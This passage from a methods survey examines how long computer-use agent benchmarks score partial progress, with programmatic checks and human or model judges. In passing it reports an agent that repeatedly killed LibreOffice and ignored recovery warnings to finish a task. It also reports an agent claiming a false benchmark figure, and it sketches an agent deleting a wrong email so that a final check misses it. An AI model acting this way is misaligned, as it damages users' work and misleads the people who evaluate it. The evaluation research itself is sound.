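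Rosset and colleagues address the first objection by reporting a yes/no outcome verdict alongside the process score. When the Universal Verifier scored a GPT-5 agent on the WebTailBench tasks, it counted 63.5% of the runs as process successes but only 39.9% as outcome successes. The knock-on rule explains only part of this gap, because the agent also isn't penalized in the process score for obstacles it cannot control, such as a login wall.

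A benchmark with programmatic checks can apply a version of the rule without a judge by changing the value each check expects. For item 6, the program would compare the PDF with the workbook as the agent saved it. For item 8, it would compare the total in the email with the sum of the three saved amounts. The mistyped run would then pass both. However, an agent that entered no invoices, exported the sheet anyway and reported a total of zero might also pass, so the program must also check that the three rows exist. For a final-state benchmark, it seems safer to score against the correct values and mark items 6 and 8 in the item list as knock-on failures.

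Other benchmarks instead make credit for later items conditional on earlier ones. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) introduces OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 long office tasks in which "gates" enforce prerequisites among dependent outcomes. In the invoice task, a gate could withhold credit for the right total unless the agent had sent the email, since a figure in an unsent draft reaches nobody. However, an error in the gate item, or in the program that checks it, also removes credit for the dependent items.

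*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes a finance benchmark that awards "make-good" credit for earlier items if the final deliverable is correct. One task gives one point for reading the client's assets and liabilities, one for correct totals, and two for a one-line file with the right content in the right folder. An agent might read the records without leaving a recognisable trace in the trajectory, and would then score 3 out of 4 for a perfect result if there were no make-good credit. The make-good rule accepts the correct file as sufficient evidence that the agent read the records. The reading item therefore affects the score only in runs that fail, where it shows whether the agent got as far as the data.

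### Weights and the bonus for finishing

The plain fraction gives every item the same weight. This is easy to explain, but it means that the PDF's existence is worth as much as the correct total. OSWorkerBench uses a weighted sum instead:

partial progress = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item *i*, and cᵢ is its score, from 0 to 1. The primary business outcome gets more weight than outputs in other applications or auxiliary confirmations, and human reviewers check the weights. With equal weights and yes/no items, the score is the fraction of items completed.

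How much the weights matter depends on where the failures are. Suppose one author thinks the workbook is the main point of the invoice task and weights its items 3, the PDF items 2 and the email items 1. Another thinks Dana's email is the main point and reverses the weights. The run with the mistyped amount has one failure in each stage, so its scores of 66.7% under the first scheme and 57.1% under the second are not far from the unweighted 62.5%. A run that gets everything right but never sends the email scores 88.9% under the first scheme and 57.1% under the second, compared with 75% with equal weights.

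Neither author is clearly wrong, since the instruction does not specify which outcome matters most. That is a good reason to weight items equally unless some are plainly minor, and to publish any unequal weights with the checklist.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, add a bonus for finishing. Their benchmark has 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and each item carries points according to its significance for the task. The partial score is

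S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every item and 0 otherwise. An unfinished task therefore gets half of its plain fraction and can never reach 50%. The stated purpose is to reward progress while strongly encouraging full completion.

Under the formula, the last item completed adds far more to the score than any other. On an eight-item task with equal points, completing seven items scores 43.75%, and completing the eighth raises the score to 100%. This may well match how users see unfinished work, but it also magnifies checking errors. If the evaluator wrongly fails one item in a perfect run, the agent loses 56.25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 under the plain fraction.

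Readers can remove the bonus to compare these scores with other benchmarks. The plain completion rate equals twice the partial score minus the full-completion rate, and this holds for averages too because the formula is linear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested in TheAgentCompany, had a partial score of 39.3% and fully completed 30.3% of the tasks. Its plain completion rate was therefore about 48.3%, and it earned an average of about 26% of the points on the tasks it did not finish.

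### Grouping items into stages

Long checklists often have a natural grouping, and a score can use it. The browser tasks from Gill and colleagues have about 25 completion items each, in about six groups. (Gill and colleagues call the groups "checkpoints", a word that other benchmarks use for single items. They are stages in the sense used here.) Suppose that a task has C stages, and that the agent passes kⱼ of the Sⱼ items in stage *j*. The study defines four measures:

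- Success rate: 1 if the agent passes every item in the task, otherwise 0.
- Average successful checkpoints: the share of stages in which the agent passes every item, (1/C) × Σ 1[kⱼ = Sⱼ].
- Average checkpoint fraction: the fraction passed in each stage, averaged over stages, (1/C) × Σ kⱼ/Sⱼ.
- Step fraction: all items passed divided by all items, Σ kⱼ / Σ Sⱼ. This is the plain fraction.

Averaging over stages implicitly changes the items' weights. In the invoice task, each of the four workbook items is worth a twelfth of the score and each PDF or email item a sixth, so a wrong row lowers the score half as much as a wrong total. One of the real tasks is to make a school presentation on the history of video games, and its stages have 6, 8, 4 and 4 items. Under the average over stages, an item about the summary slide counts twice as much as an item about the content slides because its stage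 has half as many items. Under the plain fraction, every item counts equally, so the content slides carry the most weight as a group.

The overall results show how far apart the measures can be. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Success rate | Fully completed stages | Average over stages | Plain fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 0 | 21.8 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
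| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 40.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |

The agents rank in the same order on all three partial measures, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-5.5 and Atlas are almost level on fully completed stages but about six points apart on the plain fraction. In every row the average over stages is higher than the plain fraction, which means the agents did relatively better on stages with few items.

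Counting only fully completed stages can give a more accurate score when a stage is useful only as a whole. Gill and colleagues call one of Comet's slide decks practically unusable, with a visibly broken layout. The deck scored 0.59 on the plain fraction and 0.54 on the average over stages, but only 0.14 on fully completed stages. But the measure is almost as strict as all-or-nothing scoring when errors are spread out, as in the invoice run, where one failure in each stage brings the score to zero. It works best when the user could use the result of each stage separately.

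### Where runs first fail

Scoring up to the first failure assumes that each checklist item depends on the one before it. It is a poor headline score, but the position of the first failure can help diagnose failures. For the 130 feasible multi-application tasks in WindowsWorld, Li and colleagues report the share of runs that first fail at each item. With Google's Gemini-3-pro, 39.2% of runs first fail at item 1, 22.4% at item 2 and 20.0% at item 3. They conclude that models typically go wrong at the beginning of these tasks.

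The raw shares overstate this. A run can first fail at item 3 only if it passed items 1 and 2, so later items have fewer runs left to fail. The failure rate at each item among the runs that reached it is a fairer measure.

| Item | Runs with no failure so far | Runs that first fail here | Failure rate among runs that got this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 39.2% | 39% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 22.4% | 37% |
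| 3 | 38.4% | 20.0% | 52% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 8.0% | 43% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 4.0% | 38% |

The failure rate stays around 40%, with a peak at item 3. If every item had exactly a 40% chance of stopping a run that reached it, the shares of runs first failing at items 1 to 5 would be 40%, 24%, 14%, 9% and 5%, which is close to what the study found. Most first failures would come early even if all items were equally hard.

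The rates for items 4 and 5 are rough because only about 23 runs reached item 4 and 13 reached item 5. These counts assume about 125 runs in total, which the published percentages imply because they come in steps of 0.8. A few of the runs counted here may already have finished a short checklist, which would make the true rates somewhat higher. Runs that get far are also probably on easier tasks, so the later items may be harder than these rates suggest.

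Gemini-3-flash, a smaller model that did better on this benchmark, has a clearer pattern. Its failure rate rises from 23% at item 1 to 34% at item 2 and 42% at item 3. Yet 71% of its runs first fail within those three items, and a developer who looked only at that figure might work on opening files and applications, even though the failure rate is higher later in the task.

A run can be marked as failing an item and still complete the task. Agent-S3, a system that breaks tasks into smaller parts, passed the separate judgement of the final state on 18 of the 130 tasks when it ran on Gemini-3-flash, but only about four of its runs had no failed item. At least 14 runs therefore reached an acceptable result despite being marked as failing an item. Either the item was unnecessary for the route the agent took, or the model judge made a mistake. In both cases, giving credit only up to the first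 failure would have marked down an agent that did the job.

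## Checking items with programs

An item can be marked as failed because either the agent or the evaluator made a mistake. Many benchmarks try to limit evaluator mistakes with programmatic checks, which is code that reads a file, a database or an application's state and compares it with an expected value. The code produces the same result every time it runs on the same state, and outsiders can read it to see exactly what an item requires. But it is rigid, and most of its known errors are rejections of correct work.

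### How a check works

Fu and colleagues build each check in MacAgentBench from two functions. A "getter" extracts one piece of state from the machine after the agent stops, and a "metric" compares that state with the expected value and returns pass or fail. In a multi-application task, every item has its own getter and metric.

The benchmark has 156 getters of three types.

| Type | Number | What the getters read |
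|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 88 | File contents, databases and system settings |
| AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications | 48 | The state of Mac applications, such as the events in Calendar |
| Python scripts | 20 | Results that need more processing, such as a comparison of two files or the attributes of a recording |

The 676 tasks come from 169 originals, so there is nearly one getter per original task. New tasks evidently need a fair amount of new code.

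One published check tests whether a reminder called "work" is due next week. The program reads today's date from the machine and the reminder's due date from the Reminders application, then converts both to week numbers. It passes the item if the due week equals the current week plus one. The check contains no fixed date, so it works on almost any day of the year.

The exception is the last week of December. Week numbers restart in January, so the check would require week 53 or 54 when the following week is week 1, and every correct answer would fail. The check also ignores the year, so a reminder for the right week of the wrong year would pass. Comparing full dates would fix both faults. The faults probably had little effect on the published results, since the benchmark came out in June.

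### Two invoice items in code

The pseudocode below checks items 3 and 8 of the invoice task. The supplier, invoice number and date are new details.

```
# Item 3: the row for the 96.25 invoice is correct

get_rows(path):
    open the saved workbook at path
    return each row as (supplier, number, date, amount)

row_is_correct(rows, expected):
    matches = rows with the expected invoice number
    if there is not exactly one match: return FAIL
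    pass if the supplier is the same, ignoring case and extra spaces
        and the date is the same
        and the amounts differ by less than 0.005

item_3 = row_is_correct(get_rows("Invoices_March.xlsx"),
         ("Hartley Print", "HP-2217", 18 March 2026, 96.25))

# Item 8: the email states the correct total

get_messages(recipient):
    return the text of each message to recipient
        in the mail server's record of this run

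states_total(messages, expected):
    for each message:
        numbers = all numbers in the text,
                  without currency signs or thousands separators
        if expected is in numbers: return PASS
    return FAIL

item_8 = states_total(get_messages("Dana"), 701.75)
```

Most of the decisions are in the comparison functions. The check for item 3 finds the row by invoice number, so the agent can add the three invoices in any order. It requires exactly one match because a duplicate row would distort the user's accounts.

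The check for item 8 is cruder, because free text is hard to check with code even when only one number matters. It passes any email that contains "701.75", however it is worded, so it also passes "the total is 674.75, not 701.75". It fails an email that writes the amount as "701,75", as many Europeans would. The author could require the number to follow the word "total", but that would reject "the three invoices come to 701.75".

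### What programs can check

Niu and colleagues use several kinds of check in DuMateBench. A language model drafts the checks and people review them. The table shows how each kind applies to the invoice task.

| Kind of check | Example from the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Existence and location | There is a PDF in Reports (item 5) |
| Valid format | The file opens as a PDF and is not a renamed spreadsheet |
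| Required content | The PDF contains the three new rows (item 6) |
| Forbidden content | The workbook contains no error values such as #REF! |
| Structure | The workbook still has its original sheets and columns |
| Spreadsheet values and formulas | The new rows contain the right amounts (items 1–3) |
| Protected files | The older rows match the copy from before the run (item 4, applied to rows instead of a whole file) |

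Three of these examples are not in the eight-item checklist, but an author could add them to existing items. For instance, item 5 could require a valid PDF.

For questions with a definite answer, DuMateBench stores a human-checked answer where the agent cannot read it. The evaluator also runs outside the agent's container. DuMateBench deliberately leaves out software that some tasks need, so a check run inside the container that relied on that software would fail whatever the agent did.

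Whoever writes a check also has to find where the application keeps the relevant state. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, averaging 6.9 checks per task. The checks read the state of browsers through their debugging interface and of LibreOffice through its programming interface. Other applications keep settings and history in small databases, which the code can query directly. If none of these is available, the code may be able to parse a saved file.

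### Code first in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* uses code wherever possible to check the roughly 27 items in each task. The benchmark's own websites make this easier because each one stores its data in a structured record. A setup script writes the starting record, the agent works through the ordinary web pages, and the evaluator reads the final record and any files the agent uploaded. The evaluator can therefore check whether the agent submitted a claim, for example, without interpreting a page.

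Some items need judgement, for example about whether an edited image meets a visual requirement or an email suits its context. A model judges these by answering yes/no questions. They make up 11.53% of the total score across the benchmark and at most half of any task's score.

These limits keep the judge's influence on the average small. If the judge were wrong on a tenth of the score it controls, always in the agent's favour, the benchmark's partial score would rise by a little over one percentage point. But a task that gets half its score from the judge would gain five points, and a single wrong verdict can decide whether a task counts as complete. Benchmarks would help readers by publishing the judge's share of the score for each task along with the average.

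### Checking at the end or during the run

MacAgentBench, DuMateBench, OpenComputer and OSWorld 2.0 run their checks after the agent stops. The disadvantage is that the checks can only use what is left at the end.

Suppose the agent in the invoice task emails Dana the wrong total, notices the error, deletes the message from the Sent folder and sends a correct one. A check that reads the Sent folder finds only the email with the right total. But Dana has two emails with different totals, and may already have used the wrong one.

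Real runs also include behaviour that leaves little trace in the finished work. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* run, an agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored document recovery warnings to carry on with the task. A check of the final document would not show this. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports unsafe behaviour separately from the completion score.

An evaluator can catch temporary states by checking items throughout the run, as CRAB does after each action, but long tasks would require many checks. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, so checking 27 items after every call would take more than 8,500 checks per run instead of 27. Many of these would be quick file reads, but some could interfere with the agent. For example, an AppleScript query to Reminders opens the application if it is closed, which could change the screen the agent is working from.

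Checking after every action can still miss a change that is made and undone within one action, such as when a script sends a message and then deletes it.

A log is often an easier solution. If the evaluator controls the mail server, the server can record every outgoing message where the agent cannot edit it, and the evaluator can read the record once at the end. Items 7 and 8 therefore use the server's record instead of the Sent folder. The author still has to choose a rule for passing. The pseudocode for item 8 passes if any message to Dana contains 701.75, but a stricter version would fail the item if any message contained a different total. Logs work well for messages, payments and form submissions. They are less useful for conditions that no service records, such as which map was on the screen.

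The result of a final check can depend on exactly when it runs. In applications where saving matters, Wei and colleagues try to save open work before they run their checks. This prevents an agent from failing because its correct edits were on the screen but not yet on disk, but it also gives the agent credit for a save it never made. In the invoice task, the user expects to find the new rows in the workbook later, so the evaluator should read the file as the agent left it.

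It is also worth keeping a copy of whatever the checks read, so that the evaluator can rescore old runs after correcting a faulty check. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a whole virtual machine from a snapshot is slow and takes a lot of storage, while replaying the agent's actions may not lead to the same state. DuMateBench preserves the agent's final workspace, which is practical when the results are mostly files. For the invoice task, copies of the workbook, the Reports folder and the mail record would be enough.

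### Correct work that the code rejected

Cui and colleagues also measured how often the scripts in OSWorld-Verified give the wrong verdict. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202. Reviewers checked all of these and found no false positives, meaning runs that passed without completing the task.

The recorded failures were much less reliable. Two researchers reviewed them for false negatives, meaning runs that completed the task but got no credit. One found 37 and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. The team counted those 34 as successes and kept the script's result where the researchers disagreed. By that count, the scripts were wrong about roughly one recorded failure in five, and the agent's true success rate was about 65%.

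The reviewers were specialists and agreed closely, but they had an interest in the result. The paper introduces a model-based verifier whose measured accuracy on these runs rose from 83.1% against the scripts to 92.9% against the corrected verdicts. Still, the finding broadly agrees with Dong and colleagues' smaller audit of OSWorld runs.

Cui and colleagues give three causes, each with an example.

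| Cause | Task | What the agent did | Why the script failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one accepted solution | Change Chrome's language to Korean | Changed it with shell commands | The script covers only the expected way of making the change |
| Incomplete list of answers | Name a photo after the mountain it shows | Saved it as "Mount Huashan.jpg" | The accepted names include "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not this one |
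| Ambiguous instruction | Add a column to a table that has columns A and B | Put it in column D | The script reads only column C |

The mountain example is a clear error in the check. The column example is more debatable, since many users would be annoyed by an empty column in the middle of a table. The Chrome example shows that the result of a final-state check can still depend on how the agent made the change. An application may store the same setting in more than one place, and a script that reads only one of them can miss a valid change.

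Not every benchmark reports such errors. Fu and colleagues read the logs of Claude Opus 4.6 on every MacAgentBench task and found no false positives or false negatives. That is a good sign, but it covers only the solutions that one agent chose, and the reviewers belonged to the team that wrote the checks. Another agent might solve a task in a valid way that nobody on the team had considered.

On a long checklist, rare false negatives add up, as an agent's own mistakes do. If each of 27 checks independently rejected correct work 1% of the time, a flawless agent would pass every item in only about 76% of its runs. In practice, these false negatives tend to cluster because several checks may rely on the same mistaken assumption.

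### Checks that break, and items that code cannot check

OpenComputer gives an example of such a cluster. One task asked an agent to import three photos into the photo editor darktable, tag them and give them star ratings. The agent did all of this, but the program marked four of the ten items as failed, all about the tag. The code looked for tag names in one database, while the installed version of darktable kept them in another. The query produced an error, which the program counted as a failed item.

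An error of this kind gives no information about the agent's work. A check should therefore have a third possible result, "could not check", which alerts the evaluator instead of lowering the score. A missing file is different, because the agent may never have made it, so the code has to distinguish an absent result from a broken query.

Wei and colleagues looked for more faults in the checking code by running an agent on 450 simple tasks and comparing the code's verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on at least one item in 159 tasks. In 76 of these, about 17% of all 450, the team traced the disagreement to the checking code, even though it had already passed its own tests. An automated repair process fixed 68 of the 76. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the final code's overall verdict matched that of human reviewers on 113.

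Software updates can break working checks. Fu and colleagues took 63 of their original tasks from an older benchmark and had to rewrite the evaluation scripts because a new version of macOS had changed AppleScript interfaces and application layouts. They dropped four other tasks because macOS bugs made the checks unreliable. Benchmarks can postpone this problem by keeping the same software version, as MacAgentBench does, but the tasks then gradually match the software people use less closely.

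Some items are difficult to check with any amount of code. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks because code could not fully verify at least one criterion in each. In their example, a Draw.io diagram, a program can confirm that the boxes, labels and arrow exist, but it may be unable to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. Layout and alignment are also hard to check, because the saved file may describe them only in part.

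The team's process favours tasks with outcomes that a program can inspect, so having only 17 exceptions among the benchmark's 1,000 tasks doesn't mean that code can check 98% of desktop work. The 11.53% of the score that OSWorld 2.0 leaves to a model judge is probably a better guide for long, realistic tasks, though it also depends on the choice of tasks.

### Making checks less rigid

The simplest remedy is to accept values within a margin. In one MacAgentBench task, the agent saves the current weather to a file, and the evaluator compares the file with a live report that it fetches after the run. The temperature may differ by up to 2 °C, the wind by 5 km/h, the humidity by 10 percentage points and the precipitation by 0.5 mm. These margins allow for small changes in the weather between the agent's reading and the check, but a correct file could still fail if the weather changes more than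 that.

A tolerance has to be smaller than the mistakes the item is meant to catch. In the run with the mistyped invoice, the agent emailed a total of 674.75 instead of 701.75, an error of just under 4%, so a 5% tolerance would pass that email. Amounts of money should match to the cent, but the program can usually ignore differences in capital letters, spaces or currency signs.

When the right answer can take several forms, the check can accept a list of them. Adding "Mount Huashan" to the accepted names would have fixed the photo task. Accepting any name that contains "Hua" would be too loose, because "Huangshan", a different mountain, would also pass. For the spreadsheet task, the script could search for the new column by its heading instead of reading column C.

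When no such list is possible, the author can tighten the instruction, as the OSWorld 2.0 team does. For example, "Add the new column directly to the right of column B" makes the position clear. But every added detail makes the request less like something a user would type, and it can remove a decision that the agent should have made. Specifying a column position is harmless, but if the task is to choose a suitable chart for a report, naming the chart type would remove what the item was supposed to test. It would be better to leave that item to a judge.

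## Checking items with human or model judges

A human or model judge looks at the evidence from a run and decides whether the agent completed an item. Judges can assess items that code cannot, such as whether a chart suits a report, and can accept valid solutions that nobody foresaw. But two judges may disagree about the same run, and a judge may credit work that only looks finished.

### People who watch the runs

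In the phone tests by Zhou and colleagues, human annotators watch the agent work on a real phone and score the run as it happens. They use the checklist of eight or ten items and also record whether each action was correct.

The judge spends most of this time waiting for the agent, which needs about 38.7 seconds for one cycle of planning, acting and checking. An average run has 18.8 steps, so it lasts about 12 minutes, and the 25 test tasks take about five hours. The published comparisons cover 14 combinations of agent and model, which would take about 70 hours to watch if all ran at that speed. Changing a checklist item afterwards means repeating the runs, unless someone recorded them.

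Zhou and colleagues don't state how many annotators took part, whether two people ever scored the same run, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which agent they were watching. These omissions matter most when differences are small. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the team's own agent completed 79.6% of the items and its closest rival 76.7%. The 25 tasks have between 200 and 250 items in total, so the lead is six or seven items, and a slightly generous annotator could have produced it. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the lead is 14.5 points, or at least 29 items, which generosity is much less likely to explain.

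OSWorld-Pro describes a far more careful procedure. An annotator labels every step of a run, recording which sub-goal it is aimed at, whether that sub-goal is possible, and whether the step advances or completes it. A reviewer labels the same run independently, and then the two compare their work. In an earlier version, reviewers only commented on finished labels, but they struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long runs. Agreement between annotator and reviewer reached a kappa of 0.94 on whether a step completed a sub-goal and 0.85 on whether a sub-goal was possible. The second figure is probably lower because an impossible sub-goal looks much like one whose menu option nobody has found yet.

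This labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks. A benchmark that needs only one verdict per item would take much less time, but people would still have to judge every new agent. Model judges are far cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, labelled the whole set for about $250, or 82 cents per task. It gave the right final status for 94.1% of sub-goals, compared with 95.6% for a human annotator. The task completion rates calculated from its labels were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the human. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the set for about $15, and its completion rates were off by a little over 10 points on average.

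### What evidence the judge receives

The cheapest method is to show a model the last screenshot and ask whether the agent finished. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) tested this with five vision-language models on 1,260 tasks in 42 macOS applications. The best result was 73% accuracy against human labels. Today's models are stronger, but they would still have only one screen to judge from. In the invoice task, the last screenshot might show an empty compose window or a list of sent messages. Neither would show whether the agent had damaged the older rows of the workbook.

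Giving the judge the whole run solves that problem, but a long run can have hundreds of screenshots. OSWorld-Pro sent each run in a single request of up to 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted these requests. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or input length. Even a model that accepts the whole run may miss the one screenshot, among hundreds, that settles an item.

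### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues selects a few screenshots for each item. It works in eight steps.

1. A model writes the items from the task alone, without access to the run. Further calls check how the items depend on one another and score them provisionally from the text record of the agent's actions.
2. A model rates each screenshot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to every item. In the invoice task, a screenshot of the workbook might get 9 for an invoice row and 0 for the email.
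3. For each item, the system keeps the highest-rated screenshots, up to five in the published example. Ties go to the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state.
4. A model examines the selected screenshots and writes down what each one shows about the item.
5. The system decides which conditional items apply. It also corrects assumptions in the checklist that turned out to be wrong, for example that a product is still on sale.
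6. A model scores all the items again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
7. Another call looks for lasting changes that the user did not request and deducts points for them.
8. A separate call decides the outcome by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Scoring each item twice, first without screenshots and then with them, helps the system find false claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. A judge that sees the screenshots may read the correct figure from the page and miss the agent's error. Comparing the two sets of scores makes the mismatch easier to notice.

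The process score is a weighted completion rate:

process score = Σ points earned / Σ points available

Both sums leave out conditional items that did not apply. If every item is worth one point and the judge gives no partial points, the score is the fraction of applicable items met. Rosset and colleagues count a score of 0.8 or more as a process success.

Judging a run with 47 screenshots and three items took 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots' relevance. The system can make these ratings in parallel and with a smaller model. It can also repeat the last three steps several times and use the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome, which reduces random variation but requires more calls.

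The method suits items whose evidence appears on the screen at some point. It works poorly for the preservation item in the invoice task, because the twelve older rows may never all appear in one screenshot and a changed digit is easy to overlook. Code that compares the saved workbook with the earlier copy is cheaper and more reliable for that item.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the system on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of web runs with human labels for process and outcome. All the runs come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier passed, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it failed.

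| | Internal set | External set |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 140 | 106 |
| Annotators | Microsoft staff | Two outside annotators per run |
| Kappa, outcome | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| False-positive rate, outcome | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| False-negative rate, outcome | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Kappa, process | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. Two older judges pass many more failed runs. On the internal set, WebJudge passed 22% of failed runs and rejected about as many successful runs as the Universal Verifier. WebVoyager's evaluator passed 45% of failed runs but rejected 24% of successful ones. The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark's results. On 594 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9% of them.

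The figures for the internal set probably overstate the verifier's performance somewhat, because the developers used those 140 runs to improve the system. For the external set, annotators first judged each run without help, then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and stated whether they agreed. The table uses their revised labels. Against their original labels, the verifier's kappa on the outcome is only 0.39 and its false-negative rate is 0.62. The annotators' original labels agreed with each other at 0.57. The claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only after people have read its reasoning.

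Some of the revisions were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions because the agent had set all the right filters, but a second look showed a cheaper car in the results. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure. But people tend to defer to a confident written explanation, and this design can't separate deference from correction. A third person could settle such cases by choosing between the two verdicts without knowing which one came from the model.

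Process scores are harder to agree on. Two annotators who scored the same run against the same items differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores correlated at 0.62, and the verifier's scores correlated with theirs at 0.61. A difference of a few points between two agents could easily come from judging errors, unless there are enough runs for those errors to average out.

### Judging one item at a time

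Agreement tends to be better when each item describes something specific. Li and colleagues checked their WindowsWorld judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, on 100 tasks with 518 items. Of the tasks, 24 use one application, 50 pass work from one application to the next, and 26 involve conditions or calculations. Two people labelled each item from the record of the run, and the team compared the judge's verdicts with the two labellers' consensus. Kappa was 0.87 for individual items (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91) and 0.83 for the final state (0.67 to 0.95). The second interval is wider because each task has only one final-state verdict.

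The judge's errors came mainly from information missing from the screenshots. It passed some items because an action looked successful while another window hid the real result. It failed others because the right state appeared only briefly before the agent minimised the window. These wrongly failed items could explain some of the runs that reached an acceptable final state despite a failed item. Li and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error occurred.

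WindowsWorld also tests Qwen3-VL-Plus as an agent. Working from screenshots alone, it completed 17.2% of the items, well below the best model's 43.6% but above GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3.9%. A judge may be more lenient towards runs by its own model, and the validation gives no separate error rates for those runs. Given the high overall agreement, leniency probably doesn't account for the lead of almost ten points over GPT-5.2. A second judge from another company would be a simple check. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, includes such a check. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own model family.

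*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared item-by-item judging with a single verdict on the whole run. The benchmark has 200 long web tasks with about six items each. A small Gemini model judges each item in a separate call, with access to all the screenshots and actions. Annotators labelled the items for 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The kappas below are as published, and the error rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

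| Method | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdict on each item | 0.79 | 19% | 4% |
| The same verdicts, with a pass only if every item passes | 0.85 | 13% | 3% |
| One verdict on the whole run | 0.51 | 17% | 30% |

Item-by-item judging mainly reduced false negatives. It rejected 3% of the successful runs, compared with 30% for the whole-run judge. False positives fell much less, and the judge still credited about one in five unmet items, an error rate that can't be worked out from the kappa of 0.79 alone.

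The comparison may favour the item-by-item method, because the annotators rated the same items that its judge received, while the whole-run judge did not have the checklist. It is also unclear how many items the first row covers. Jang and colleagues mention 1,225, but that is the total for all 200 tasks, and 120 runs would have about 730.

The two methods also rank some agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than GPT-5.4 under whole-run judging (25.0% against 21.5%) but lower when every item has to pass (31.0% against 33.5%).

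### Items with a source, and permission to abstain

A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess when the evidence is missing. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, also let the judge answer "abstain". They tested the method on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that agents carry out with tools and files, so the judge reads an execution log instead of screenshots. The judge may count displayed tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's own claims.

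The method also requires a model writing the checklist to include a word-for-word quotation from the task in every item, and a program rejects any item whose quotation isn't in the task. This makes invented requirements easier to catch, though a model can still attach a real quotation to a requirement that goes beyond it. The rule is awkward for preservation items. In the invoice task, the model would have to attach the item about the older rows to a phrase such as "add the three invoices".

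The score is the number of items marked yes divided by the number marked yes or no. Qin and colleagues report it with "evidence coverage", the share of items the judge could decide. Readers need both figures because the score leaves out undecided items. Suppose a judge on the invoice task marks four items yes and one no, and abstains on three. The score is 4/5, or 80%, with coverage of 5/8. The true completion rate could be anywhere from 50%, if the agent met none of the undecided items, to 87.5%, if it met all three.

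Excluding undecided items can also favour an agent that leaves little evidence. When Qin and colleagues counted every abstention as a failure, the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445, in a version of the score that also includes the official result. This suggests that when evidence is missing, the agent often didn't do the work. They kept the original rule because a gap in the log doesn't prove that the agent failed. Both positions are reasonable, and an evaluator who publishes the number of abstentions lets readers calculate the score either way.

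The team tested the method by checking how well scores based only on the log separate runs that pass the benchmark's official tests from runs that fail. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is chance. The checklist reached 0.689, and a single overall rating by the same judge model reached 0.619. The paired estimate of the difference is 0.056, smaller than the gap between those two figures, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so the checklist's advantage is likely but not certain.

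Five human annotators assessed 96 runs from 12 tasks before seeing the checklist. When they preferred one of two runs on the same task, the checklist score matched their preference 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the overall rating. The annotators had trouble judging runs from the logs too. They gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress and failing runs 7.88, because the log often doesn't show the fault in the finished file.

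Letting a judge abstain doesn't make up for missing evidence. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs got the same score. Items like these need a test that runs the repaired software.

Permission to abstain also doesn't guarantee that the judge reads the evidence closely. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to "no" in 73.5% of cases and to "no" or "abstain" in 78.1%. It still gave credit in the remaining 21.9%. An evaluator could run the same test on the invoice task by changing the total in the email from 701.75 to 674.75.

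### How judge errors move the score

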